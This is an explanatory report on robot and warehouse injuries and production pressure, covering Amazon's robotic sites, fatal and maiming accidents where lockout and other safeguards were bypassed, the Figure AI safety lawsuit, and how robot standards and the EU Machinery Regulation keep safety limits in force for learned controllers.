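George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that the increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp around Amazon's annual Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. This suggests that the layout of robotic warehouses is not the only cause, since its effect should be about the same all year. Busy periods also bring overtime and new staff, so the pace of work may not explain the whole difference.

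Second, the researchers analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the job as "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to work at an older warehouse. They also reported pick rates that were two to three times as high in some cases, and said the work was so repetitive that some burned out or stopped paying attention. People who post online may not be typical, but these posts are more convincing than pure complaints because they also mention what workers liked.

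Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses would get robots, so the 40% and 77% associations may partly reflect other differences between the sites, such as age, size or the goods they handled.

People can get hurt this way without coming near a moving robot, so separation monitoring and force limits offer no protection. A faster robot can make the problem worse. The same could happen in a factory where a learned policy shortens a robot's cycle time and a person has to load its parts by hand.

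### Two meanings of a serious injury

Reveal had reached an apparently opposite conclusion in 2020. It analysed internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020).

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a serious injury. Reveal counted any injury that led to days off or job restrictions as serious, according to a news report carried by Techyes. Burtch and colleagues counted an injury as severe only if the worker missed work. If a picker strains a shoulder and spends two weeks on light duty without missing work, the injury is serious by Reveal's definition but non-severe by that of Burtch and colleagues.

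Both results can be true. For example, if a traditional warehouse has 100 injuries a year, 30 leading to days off and 70 to light duty, then by the percentages from Burtch's group, a similar robotic warehouse would have 18 leading to days off and 124 to light duty. The robotic warehouse would have 40% fewer severe injuries, but its total, the measure Reveal used, would be 142 instead of 100.

The total rises if fewer than about 66 of the original 100 injuries lead to days off. The number would have to be 23 to match Reveal's 50% increase. This reconciles the two comparisons only roughly, because they used different methods and some of the non-severe injuries may not have led to light duty.

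A manager can also change an injury's classification from severe to non-severe by finding the worker a light job instead of sending them home. If robotic sites have more light jobs, some of the 40% decrease may reflect staffing and not safer work. In the example, though, reclassification could account for at most 12 of the 54 additional light-duty cases. The pace of work is a good candidate explanation for the rest.

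### Amazon's reply and its own figures

Amazon disputed Reveal's classification of serious injuries and said that the time it gives people to recover inflated the numbers. Recovery time is a reasonable objection to comparing Amazon with other companies, since a more generous employer will record more days off. It is a weaker objection to comparing Amazon's own warehouses, unless the robotic ones gave people more time to recover.

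Amazon reported that its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer incidents with time away from work than its other sites in 2022, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023). Recordable injuries are the broadest category and include those that require medical treatment but no days off or work restrictions.

| Comparison | Type of injury | Robotic sites compared with others |
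|---|---|---|
| Reveal, published 2020 | Days off or job restrictions | 50% higher |
| Burtch and colleagues, 2016–2020 | Days off | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues, 2016–2020 | No days off, often light duty | 77% higher |
| Amazon, 2022 | Time away from work | 18% lower |
| Amazon, 2022 | All recordable injuries | 15% lower |

Amazon and Burtch's group agree that fewer people at robotic sites missed work because of an injury. They disagree about total injuries, and the definitions explain less of that difference. If the 40% and 77% figures had still applied in 2022, total injuries could have been 15% lower only if nearly four-fifths of injuries at traditional sites led to days off. Injuries that led to days off should also have been 40% lower, not 18%.

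Amazon says it has redesigned jobs and equipment to reduce strain, so conditions may have changed by 2022. Amazon's percentages compare two groups of sites and may not account for differences in size, age or products. Reveal's comparison has the same weakness, so dismissing only Amazon's would be unfair. Site-by-site data for 2022 and later, including pick rates, would help show whether the robotic warehouses improved.

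Injury logs may also omit workers who never report an injury. Day (2023) describes a University of Illinois Chicago survey of Amazon's US warehouse workers. Of all respondents, 69% said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion at work, and 34% said they had done so at least three times. Exhaustion isn't an injury, and people in pain may have been more likely to respond, but the result is a reason not to treat a low recorded injury rate as proof that a job is comfortable.

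### Soteria and Elderwand

Amazon had also studied the pace of work internally. In December 2024, the Democratic majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee described two of these studies in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, a report based partly on company documents.

According to the Senate staff, Amazon started the first study, Project Soteria, in 2020 to identify what was causing injuries. The project team found a link between working speed and injuries. They recommended keeping two measures from the pandemic (more time off and a pause in disciplining people who missed speed targets), but Amazon's leadership declined.

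Project Elderwand, which followed in 2021, estimated that a worker at a robotic site could pick 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift before the risk of injury increased. According to the Senate staff, Amazon did not adopt a proposal to keep workers below this number, because it was concerned about the effect on customers.

A limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift averages 194 an hour, or one every 18.6 seconds without breaks. A worker picking 400 items an hour, the highest rate Reveal reported, would pass the limit in less than five hours. Few people would keep up that rate all day, but even an average of 200 an hour would exceed the limit by the end of the shift.

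Amazon called the Senate report selective and out of date, and said its expectations of workers were safe and reasonable. It also said another team had reviewed Soteria's methods and found its conclusions about pace and injuries invalid.

This could well be true. Pace is hard to study because fit and experienced people tend to pick faster and may also get hurt less, which can hide a real effect. More inexperienced staff work during busy weeks, which can exaggerate the effect. Outsiders would need both teams' data and methods to judge who was right. The committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, was also a prominent critic of Amazon, so his staff had little reason to choose documents that favoured the company.

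The Senate report nevertheless shows, as injury logs cannot, that Amazon's own staff considered the number of picks a safety matter and proposed a limit on it, whatever the correct threshold is. The limit would have reduced output, and the company did not adopt it. Production pressure acted here on a limit meant to protect people, much as the optimisation theory predicts for a robot's speed limit.

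### Missing hours, targets and controllers

Most of the robot injury records lack three pieces of information that would help connect injuries with production pressure. The first is how long people spend within a robot's reach. Suppose a plant's robot injuries fall from two a year to one, while the time people spend inside its robot cells falls from 1,000 hours to 250. The injury rate per hour inside the cells has then doubled. Gihleb's injury rates use all hours worked, including those spent nowhere near a robot.

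The second is the production target at the time. A coder can tell from a short description that someone was clearing a jam, but usually not whether the line was behind schedule or the worker had a quota. Burtch's group could use Prime Day as a substitute for this information because the whole company gets busier at once. An ordinary factory has no such obvious signal, so researchers would need records of its targets and stoppages for each shift.

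The third is whether the robot's controller was learned. Suresh's group suggests recording the robot's model number after an injury, which would help with most questions but not this one, because the same model of arm can run a fixed program on one line and a learned policy on the next. Investigators would also need the software version, the speed limits in force and a recording of the commands sent to the robot before the accident.

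Even with perfect records, it would take a long time to detect a difference in accident rates. Gihleb's figures imply that the United States had about 200,000 industrial robots in 2011. If that number is roughly right for the places and years Sanders and colleagues studied, their 54 accidents with stationary robots amount to about one severe accident a year for every 30,000 robots. A thousand robots with learned policies could be ten times as dangerous and still cause only one severe accident every three years.

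## Incident reports and surveys on bypassed safeguards

Investigations of individual accidents sometimes record the production pressure that injury statistics leave out. These investigations cover few cases, usually the worst ones, but they can include video, emails and sworn testimony about why a person entered a cell without stopping the robot properly.

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, became the first person known to be killed by a robot. He had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts that an automatic retrieval system was supposed to deliver, and one of the system's arms struck him. A jury later awarded his family $10 million. Accounts differ on whether he climbed up because the system was too slow or because its count of the parts was wrong.

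### Regina Elsea's death at Ajin

Much better records exist for the death of Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker at Ajin USA, which makes car parts for Hyundai and Kia in Cusseta, Alabama. The fullest account is *JOON, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a 2023 decision by a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' appeals against OSHA.

On Elsea's line, robots in a row of cells welded dashboard frames. People regularly had to enter the cells to replace worn welding tips or wipe dust off the sensors that detect parts. Ajin's written procedure required them to put the robots in manual mode, open the gate, and each hang a personal lock on it. The lock keeps the gate open, which prevents the robots from starting.

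On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in one of the cells. A security camera recorded the line for over an hour, and the judge's timestamps show who entered the cells without locking out.

| Time before the robot struck Elsea | Who entered a cell |
|---|---|
| 15 min 35 s | Elsea, walking past a supervisor |
| 11 min 25 s | Another employee |
| 11 min | Elsea, into a different cell |
| 8 min | A team leader |
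| About 1 min 20 s | The assembly manager and several employees, into the cell with the fault |
| 1 min 17 s | Another employee, into the same cell |
| 36 s | The supervisor |
| 9 s | Elsea |

The robot then started and its arm crushed Elsea against another piece of equipment. She was standing about half a metre from her supervisor. The camera did not capture the impact, so the judge inferred when it happened from the reactions of people at the control panel. Elsea died in hospital the next day.

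In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rules that caused a death. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers had entered cells without lockout at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of supervisors who did not stop them. In two other instances the supervisors went in themselves. The court ordered Ajin to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate, and put the company on probation under a safety compliance plan.

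Published accounts of Elsea's last entry into the cell differ. Bloomberg's *Inside Alabama’s auto jobs boom* (2017), which the website Portside reprinted, describes Elsea and three co-workers waiting several minutes for a maintenance technician who never came, after which she picked up a tool and went in to clear the fault herself. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M*, a 2016 press release, says all four workers went in together. The judge, who had the video and heard witnesses, found that two supervisors and other employees were already inside when she entered. She followed her supervisors into a cell that none of them had locked out, whereas the Bloomberg account makes her sound like an impatient novice acting alone.

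The judge's decision doesn't explain what made the robot start. Bloomberg's article suggests that Elsea set it off by working on it, but nobody seems to have established this. Lockout would have protected her whatever the trigger was. Her supervisor conceded at the trial that a single lock from anyone in the cell would have kept the robot still.

### What managers knew

Ajin's managers knew about the problem for at least 20 months before Elsea died. In October 2014 the general manager for human resources warned other managers by email that employees were skipping or bypassing lockout and that some managers condoned it. In November 2015 the safety manager called this an ongoing issue that management had not addressed. On 5 May 2016, six weeks before the death, he warned managers again that nobody was strictly enforcing the lockout rule. Ajin admitted all of this in its plea agreement.

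The supervisor testified that before that day he had never seen anyone enter a cell without locking out. The judge called this testimony fabricated. He was struck by how ordinary the behaviour looked on the video, and wrote that "none of the employees hesitate or break stride" as they go in, and that they don't look round to check whether a supervisor is watching.

The judge dismissed, for lack of proof, OSHA's charge that Ajin had failed to give workers locks. Bloomberg had reported this charge in 2017 as a finding that the company disputed. About 22 of some 30 employees interviewed had told OSHA that they had no locks. But an inventory showed that several of them had signed for locks, and two of those testified that they did eventually get one. One added that the plant ran short and she had to share. The judge also dismissed four sets of lockout violations that rested on weak statements,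 and upheld eight. Including the charges that Ajin had stopped contesting, the penalties total about $1.33 million, roughly half of what OSHA had proposed.

Ajin argued that OSHA was biased against Korean companies. The judge found no evidence that the agency had acted out of any such motive.

### The quota of 420 frames

Many accounts of Elsea's death mention a quota of 420 dashboard frames per shift. The number comes from Bloomberg's interview with Amber Meadows, who worked beside her. Meadows said the team seldom made more than 350. She said, "We were always trying to make our numbers so we could go home." The World Socialist Web Site's *Auto parts company ordered to pay $1.5 million* repeats the figure and credits Bloomberg for the quotation, so it isn't an independent source.

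Meadows also testified before the judge, who believed her account of entering cells without lockout, although she had misremembered her training. He found that employees skipped lockout and that managers knew and let them. He did not have to decide why, and in his decision he neither mentioned the quota nor found that a production target caused the death.

Some of the testimony does concern time. Another operator said that changing a robot's welding tips took three to four minutes with lockout and one to two minutes without it. Meadows changed tips four or five times a day and described the job as "Hurry up. Change it and get out."

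According to Bloomberg, Elsea worked 12-hour shifts. If the quota covered a full shift, the team needed to produce a frame every 103 seconds, and at 350 frames it was two hours of work short. Skipping lockout saved each operator about two minutes per tip change, or eight to ten minutes a day. If all four people on the team skipped it, and each lockout would have stopped the whole line, they saved, by a rough estimate, 32 to 40 minutes a shift, or about 20 frames.

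So the shortcut recovered less than a third of the gap, even on generous assumptions. Clearing sensors would add something, but nobody testified how long that took. The team would have missed its target with or without lockout. By this calculation, following the rule would have lost about 20 frames out of 350, or 6% of output. That is a modest loss for the company, but a tired worker who has just watched the line stand still for several minutes may notice mainly the two minutes.

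Elsea also had her own reasons to please her managers. Bloomberg reports that she was working seven days a week in the hope of getting a permanent job, which would have raised her pay from $8.75 to $10.50 an hour.

David Michaels, who headed OSHA at the time, attributed the pressure to Hyundai and Kia. He said their targets were so high that their suppliers' staff often had to work six or seven days a week, and that Ajin appeared to have cut corners on safety to reduce the cost of meeting them. He had warned both carmakers about this in 2015. His opinion is informed, but his agency was prosecuting the case. Hyundai's American plant told Bloomberg that safety is a top priority and that it requires its suppliers to comply with OSHA's standards. Elsea's father wrote in a statement to the criminal court, "She was killed to keep the line moving."

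### Production pressure with a price attached

The same Bloomberg article cites sworn testimony on the cost of a stoppage, though the case involves a metal press and not a robot. In April 2013, a supervisor at Matsu Alabama, a Honda supplier, moved a janitor, Reco Allen, from cleaning to a stamping press for the rest of the night. The plant was making 60% of its quota, and its general manager testified that Honda could have charged the plant $20,000 for every minute the shortage held up Honda's line.

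The press had a light curtain, a row of beams meant to stop the machine when someone stands too close, but the beams did not detect Allen and the press closed on his arms. He lost his right hand and parts of three fingers on the left. Three years earlier, a worker on the safety committee had reported a near miss on an identical machine, and in 2012 Allen's press had crushed someone else's hand. The general manager testified that he had then proposed adding beams for $6,000 to $7,000, but a vice president rejected the proposal and told him to fit a $150 bar instead.

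The better safeguard would have cost about as much as Honda's charge for 20 seconds. It might also have stopped the press more often, but Bloomberg doesn't report that anyone raised this objection. A judge found that the company had shown conscious disregard or plain indifference to Allen's safety. The company's lawyer said that Allen had been trained and didn't follow the rules.

Managers at Matsu kept using a safeguard they knew had a blind spot, and then, under pressure from a customer, assigned an untrained man to work in front of it. This put him at risk without anyone having to switch the safeguard off.

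### The allegations over Ronald Adams's death

On 7 April 2025 a machine crushed Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old skilled tradesman, at the Stellantis engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. According to MoparInsiders, he was on a small crew working on a $150 million overhaul of the plant for a new family of engines. ClubAlfa, a car news site, reports that he was repairing a large industrial washer when the machine caught him between a robotic arm and a conveyor. White (2025) describes the machine as an overhead gantry. Both descriptions may refer to the same equipment, since a gantry robot is an arm that travels on rails above its work.

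Court filings allege that somebody used a so-called cheater key to "electronically bypass" a mechanism meant to keep the machinery without power, according to ClubAlfa. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, although ClubAlfa writes that the filings "reveal" it. A Stellantis spokesperson said that employee safety is "at the forefront of every decision we make", which does not address the key.

The allegation of production pressure has a weaker source. White is the labour editor of the World Socialist Web Site, which has been running its own inquiry with an allied workers' organisation. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2025), speakers at an inquiry hearing said that the plant's reopening was more than a year late and that managers pressed workers to hurry repairs and bypass lockout. The site also reports that, after the death, workers received emails telling them to return their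 cheater keys. Those emails, if they exist, would be important evidence that such keys were in general use. But the site is a campaigning organisation that cannot compel testimony, and nobody cross-examined the inquiry's witnesses for the company. In late July 2025, White said that Stellantis, the union and Michigan's safety regulator had still not explained how Adams died.

No one disputes that he was doing maintenance during a retooling. A retooling can put a plant under strong production pressure even while it is making nothing, because every day of delay postpones all of its output.

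### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Only one of these cases involves learned control, and it is a lawsuit over a firing. Figure AI makes humanoid robots and runs them with its own vision-language-action model. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he says that Figure fired him days after his most detailed safety complaints, and that it had dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

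The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* summarises the complaint in more detail. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 produced more than 20 times the force that causes pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash 6 mm deep, and that another came within about 60 cm of kicking someone in the head. He says that Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. Managers allegedly blocked other measures that would have made the robot less impressive to investors, and cut back a safety plan after the investors who had seen it invested.

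Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". It had not yet filed its response when the blog post appeared. Gruendel's own account gives mixed evidence about his performance. He says he received a raise and a good review weeks before the dismissal, which the company then attributed to a change in business direction. A few months earlier, he had publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", though mainly in connection with its battery.

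Even if every allegation is true, the case provides little evidence about learned policies in particular, because the same robot running a fixed program could hit just as hard. The refrigerator incident and the near kick are more relevant, but it is unclear from the summary whether the trained model, a conventional balance controller or a faulty part caused those movements.

The lawsuit does describe a different kind of pressure, since Figure had no customer charging it by the minute for late parts. If Gruendel is right, pressure from investors and a launch date affected the robot's design before anyone had a quota to meet with it. A factory that bought such a robot would inherit those design decisions and might not know about them.

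### How often people bypass safeguards

Court cases can't show how common it is to bypass safeguards. The best-known figure comes from a 2006 study by Germany's statutory accident insurers, which estimated that 37% of the safeguards on metalworking machines were bypassed, some permanently and some occasionally.

The reasons people gave for bypassing safeguards mostly concerned getting the work done. Laziness or bravado explains little of it. Safeguards interrupted the process, slowed it down or blocked the view of the tool, and they made some jobs, such as setting up a machine or finding a fault, awkward or impossible. For example, a person who has to watch a part move to find out why it jams cannot see it with the door closed, and opening the door stops the machine.

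The 37% figure is a 20-year-old estimate from questionnaires, not inspections, and it covers metalworking machines in general rather than robot cells. It also counts devices such as guards and switches, so a survey like this would have missed what happened at Ajin. People there left out a procedure, but as far as the judge's decision shows, nobody tampered with a device.

The share of devices found bypassed can also understate the danger. Suppose an operator of the milling cell that jams once an hour for six minutes bypasses the gate switch only while clearing jams. The switch is then bypassed 10% of the time, so an inspector who visits at random will probably find it working. But it protects nobody, because people are inside the cell only during that 10%.

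The Ajin case allows a rare comparison of ways to measure the same behaviour. In March 2016 an OSHA inspector walked through the plant and saw nobody breaking the lockout rules. Operators later testified that supervisors had told them OSHA was in the building, and one said that people scrambled to put on missing protective gear. Interviews after the accident produced more admissions, but they were unreliable. One operator had signed a statement that some people entered cells without locking out, but at the trial he denied telling OSHA that his supervisor knew. The security camera, which everybody had apparently forgotten, recorded at least seven entries without lockout in about 15 minutes.

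An inspector would have recorded no violations, but the camera footage showed almost everyone committing them. This is one bad plant, so its rate can't be used to correct the German figure. It is still a good reason to distrust low figures from announced inspections, and to prefer cameras or logs of gate openings where workers will accept them.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

In his 1997 article *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an influential explanation of how a workplace gets into this state. He pictures the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company loses money and fails; beyond the second, the work is more than people can bear; and beyond the third, accidents happen.

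Within this space, people constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers push them away from economic failure, towards cheaper and faster methods, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the boundary where accidents happen, and safety campaigns counter them only while someone keeps the campaigns going. People can easily tell when they are near economic failure or overload, because budget problems and physical strain show up quickly. The accident boundary is usually invisible until somebody crosses it, because a plant has several layers of protection and breaching one normally has no effect.

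Operators' experience can mislead them about risk. If entering a cell without lockout carries a one in 100,000 chance of serious injury (an invented figure), an operator who does it 4.5 times a day for 300 days a year makes 1,350 entries and has a 98.7% chance of finishing the year unhurt. She will reasonably conclude that it is safe. Ten such operators make 13,500 entries a year, so the plant can expect a serious injury about every seven years. In a plant with high turnover, few workers would remember the last one.

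Much of what happened at Ajin fits this account. Skipping lockout immediately saved time and effort, it had become routine, and new workers learned it by watching their supervisors. Rasmussen also stressed that accidents result from decisions by many people who each see only part of the problem. At Ajin, these people would include the carmakers' buyers, the managers who left emails unanswered, and the supervisors trying to restart a stopped line.

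The word "drift" implies that practice got worse over time, and the Ajin record doesn't show that. The first warning email, from 2014, already describes people ignoring the rule, and they may never have followed it. The boundary was also visible, since three emails had pointed it out and the safety manager who wrote the lockout procedure testified that skipping it could be exceedingly dangerous. The judge called the managers' behaviour conscious disregard, which is harsher than "drift" and seems more accurate. Rasmussen's model fits the operators better, since they had mostly their own uneventful experience to go by.

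Rasmussen's model fits the other cases less well. Matsu's vice president rejected a specific proposal after an injury. If the allegations about Dundee are true, people there had a key made for bypassing lockout, and someone must have handed out the keys. Gruendel says that executives who had read a safety plan changed it within months. Economic pressure plays a part in each case, as Rasmussen would expect, but the steps towards the boundary were large and deliberate.

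The model can also be made to fit almost any accident at a busy company, because the accident can be described afterwards as drift under pressure. These cases all come to light because something went wrong, so a fair test would need records from before an accident, preferably from plants that never have one. A plant could log each time a gate opens and whether someone applies a lock, then compare this with how far the line is behind its target. Rasmussen's account predicts that lockouts become rarer when the line falls behind, and that after a safety campaign the rate recovers and then slowly declines again. If lockouts were equally rare in quiet and busy weeks, poor training or a shortage of locks would be the likelier cause. Ajin's hour of video is too short to distinguish these explanations.

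The two explanations lead to different remedies. If people skip lockout because it takes two minutes, a faster way to lock the cell or a sensor that doesn't clog with dust will help more than another warning email. If managers know the risk and accept it, the remedy has to change the consequences they face for doing so.

### Whether a learned policy has injured anyone

No injury in these cases or in US robot accident records has been traced to a learned policy. Ajin's robots used ordinary programmed automation, moving on when sensors detected that the previous step was finished. The reports on Adams's death mention no learned control, and Gruendel's allegations that robots nearly hit people do not involve injuries.

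Because so few learned policies are in use, this is weak evidence that they are safe. A learned policy might have cleared the fault that stopped Elsea's line without anyone having to go in.

The danger arises when a learned policy fails to recover by itself and an operator has to step in. On a programmed line, an experienced operator knows more or less what the robot is waiting for. A policy that keeps trying to recover could start moving again at any moment, perhaps because the operator's hand has changed the camera image. Operators who have watched it solve most of its own problems would also have less practice at locking out. A lock on the gate would still protect them, as long as they took the two minutes to use it.

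## Engineering and legal requirements that keep safety limits in force

A safety limit usually reduces output, so people have a reason to loosen it. Engineers can make a limit hard to change, make every change visible, or remove the need to bypass it. Laws can require these measures and punish employers who ignore them. The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect, consisting of calculations, component tests, and accidents that a measure would have prevented.

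### The 2025 robot standards

ISO 10218, the main international standard for robot safety, covers the robot in Part 1 and the application and cell in Part 2. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, reports that the new edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few. She chaired the ISO group responsible for collaborative robots and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. Part 2 now includes the separation and force rules from ISO/TS 15066. Part 2 also applies to plants that buy a robot and build the cell themselves, although Nelson Shea warns that many of them think it doesn't.

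She expects the 2011 edition to remain valid until about spring 2027. The old version lapses in Slovakia on 31 March 2027, according to that country's adoption of the new Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025).

The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, appeared in October 2025, according to ANSI, the US standards institute. It adds a third part for companies that use robot cells, and The Robot Report notes that the ISO standards do not cover these companies' requirements. Robotics and Automation News (2026) explains that the risk often comes from how people use, reconfigure and maintain a cell rather than from the robot itself. Production pressure affects these same activities, so the third part is probably the most relevant addition.

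These standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes them binding. ANSI does not list learned control among the main changes, so engineers have to apply the general requirements to it.

### Safety controllers separate from the policy

A learned policy cannot raise a limit that a separate safety-rated controller enforces. Suppose the policy in the milling cell commands 2.0 m/s and the safety controller has a limit of 1.0 m/s. The controller measures the arm's actual speed and triggers a protective stop as soon as that speed exceeds 1.0 m/s. To avoid wasting time on frequent stops, engineers can add an ordinary safety filter that scales the policy's commands down to 0.95 m/s. If the filter fails, the safety controller still stops the arm.

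The widely used standard ISO 13849 grades safety controllers by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required performance level d, which means a probability of less than one in a million per hour. A controller that only just met this would fail dangerously about once in 114 years of continuous running. According to IDEC, a manufacturer of safety switches, the 2025 edition sets the required performance of the safety functions in a mandatory annex.

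Engineers can calculate these probabilities from the failure rates of the components and the way the circuits check each other, but nobody can do the same for a large neural network. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a network fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or about four months for a thousand robots running day and night. If the developers then retrain the network, the earlier test hours are only weak evidence about the new version.

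*Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes AI that performs part of a safety function from AI that works outside it. It also separates technologies that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those that have no adequate method yet. The report describes using a supervising function to keep an AI system within fixed limits, as the safety controller does in the milling cell. Its guidance is not binding.

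The reliability calculation is good evidence that a separate controller will enforce the limit, but it doesn't address whether the limit is right. A speed monitor doesn't register that the arm now carries a heavier part or that the policy has started throwing things, and a scanner cannot stop the arm for a person it doesn't detect. The decline in Ohio's robot injury claims cannot establish how much such controllers help in practice.

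### Locked settings and records of changes

Safety controllers normally require a password before anyone can change their limits. This stops an operator in a hurry from raising the speed, but not an engineer who has the password and a cycle-time target to meet. A plant can reduce this risk by requiring a second person, who is not responsible for output, to approve each change.

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will make some of this record-keeping compulsory for new machines from 20 January 2027. A machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not. Its log of interventions and safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

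If such a log shows that somebody raised the speed limit from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s at 2 a.m., an hour after the line fell behind, an inspector knows what to ask and whom. Without the log, the inspector would see only the current limit.

Records help only if somebody acts on them. Ajin's managers had written warnings about skipped lockouts for 20 months before Regina Elsea died. Records can also miss an important change, such as a smaller safety penalty in the developer's training script. A plant that relies on penalties would have to record them along with the data and tests for each version of the policy.

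### Checking the cell again after a change

Changing a robot cell can invalidate the measurements behind its safety settings. If the plant raises the example arm's speed limit from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s, the required separation grows from 1.40 to 1.64 m. A scanner still set to 1.40 m would let a person get 24 cm too close before triggering the stop.

| Change | What may no longer be correct | What to check |
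|---|---|---|
| Higher speed | Stopping distance and contact force | Stopping tests at the new limit, scanner zones |
| Heavier part | Braking time and effective mass | Stopping tests with the part in the gripper |
| New gripper | Contact pressure and places where a hand could get trapped | Impact tests, permitted contact speed |
| New policy | How the robot recovers, restarts and handles parts | Trials with faults, dropped parts and obstructed views |
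| New layout | What the sensors can see | Hidden areas and distances to walls and benches |

Standards writers call this discipline management of change. ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026), the user standard for robots that drive around a site, uses the term and applies it to the surroundings as well as the robot. A new stack of pallets, for example, can hide a person from a sensor even if nobody has touched the robot.

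Learned policies make the problem harder because developers may update them often. Suppose a developer releases a new version every week, and a full set of safety tests stops the cell for one day of a five-day work week. The plant would lose 20% of the cell's output and would probably stop updating the policy or running the tests.

A separate safety controller reduces the testing needed after each policy update. If it limits the arm's speed, space and force, the worst-case stopping distance is the same for every policy that handles the same parts, so the plant doesn't have to measure it again. Testing can then concentrate on hazards the controller can't prevent, such as dropped parts and unexpected restarts. Developers can repeat many of these tests in simulation, but repeated runs won't reveal a hazard that the simulation leaves out.

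European law will treat a change to a machine as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires either new guards that involve altering the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it. A policy that moves the robot faster within the existing limits would probably not qualify. If the robot also threw parts out of the cell and the plant had to add an interlocked screen, the change probably would.

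### Designs that remove the reason to enter

People bypass a safeguard less if it doesn't get in their way. ISO's standard on interlocks, *Safety of machinery* (2024), therefore has a clause on designing machines to minimise the motivation to defeat an interlock, and an annex about that motivation. For the milling cell, a designer would ask why an operator might hold the gate switch closed. If the operator does it to see a jam better, a window or a camera may work better than a switch that is harder to tape over.

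The 2024 edition also covers trapped-key systems. The operator can remove the key only after switching the machine off, and needs it to open the gate. While the key is in the gate, nobody can use it to switch the machine back on. The standard addresses how the system retains its keys and how keys are copied. A spare key would defeat the system, as a cheater key allegedly did at the Stellantis plant in Dundee. The European version was amended again in 2026, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery*.

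The best way to avoid an unsafe entry is usually to make it unnecessary. Suppose the milling cell gets a hatch and a long hook, so the operator can clear a jam in two minutes from outside, without going near the arm. With one jam an hour, the cell then runs for 58 minutes and makes 116 castings, compared with 108 when the operator had to go in for six minutes. The learned policy that took 27 seconds per casting but jammed three times an hour would make 120 instead of 93.

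The Machinery Regulation supports this approach by requiring manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene and to put adjustment and maintenance points outside danger zones. If a blockage is likely despite precautions, manufacturers must provide any equipment needed to clear it safely. Guards must not be easy to bypass and must obstruct the view of the work as little as possible. These requirements address some of the reasons people gave for bypassing safeguards in the German survey, including blocked views and interrupted work.

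Design changes that remove reasons to enter a robot cell have a more predictable effect on injuries than most measures. At Ajin, an automatic tip changer and a sensor that workers could clean through the fence would have removed most of the entries, regardless of anyone's attitude to lockout. But no design removes every entry, and the remaining ones are likely to be rare, so workers will have had less practice at doing them safely.

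### What the Machinery Regulation requires of machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot that continues training in a factory therefore may not learn a shorter safety distance in order to save time.

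Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space. A safety-rated position monitor can keep a robot within its movement space. Limiting its tasks is harder when it runs a vision-language-action model, which takes written instructions and can attempt almost anything, so the manufacturer will have to decide which jobs the robot may do.

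These machines must be able to record the safety system's decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Authorities can request the data only to check that the machine complies. The requirement seems to cover the safety system's decisions, not every command from the policy. After an accident, investigators might learn that the arm stopped 80 milliseconds after a scanner detected somebody, but not why the policy had sent it there. Researchers who want to compare learned and programmed robots would need access to more data.

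Learned safety components face stricter checks. According to the European Parliament's summary, six categories of product must be assessed by a third party. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Another covers such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine, but then only those systems need the assessment.

A neural network that detects people and decides when the robot must stop would clearly fall within these categories. A learned policy that only moves the arm while a conventional safety controller supervises it would seem to fall outside them. Conventional devices that detect people are on a different list, and manufacturers can often assess these products themselves if they follow the relevant standards. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep learned software out of the safety function, which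 is useful because the separate controller is also the better-tested design.

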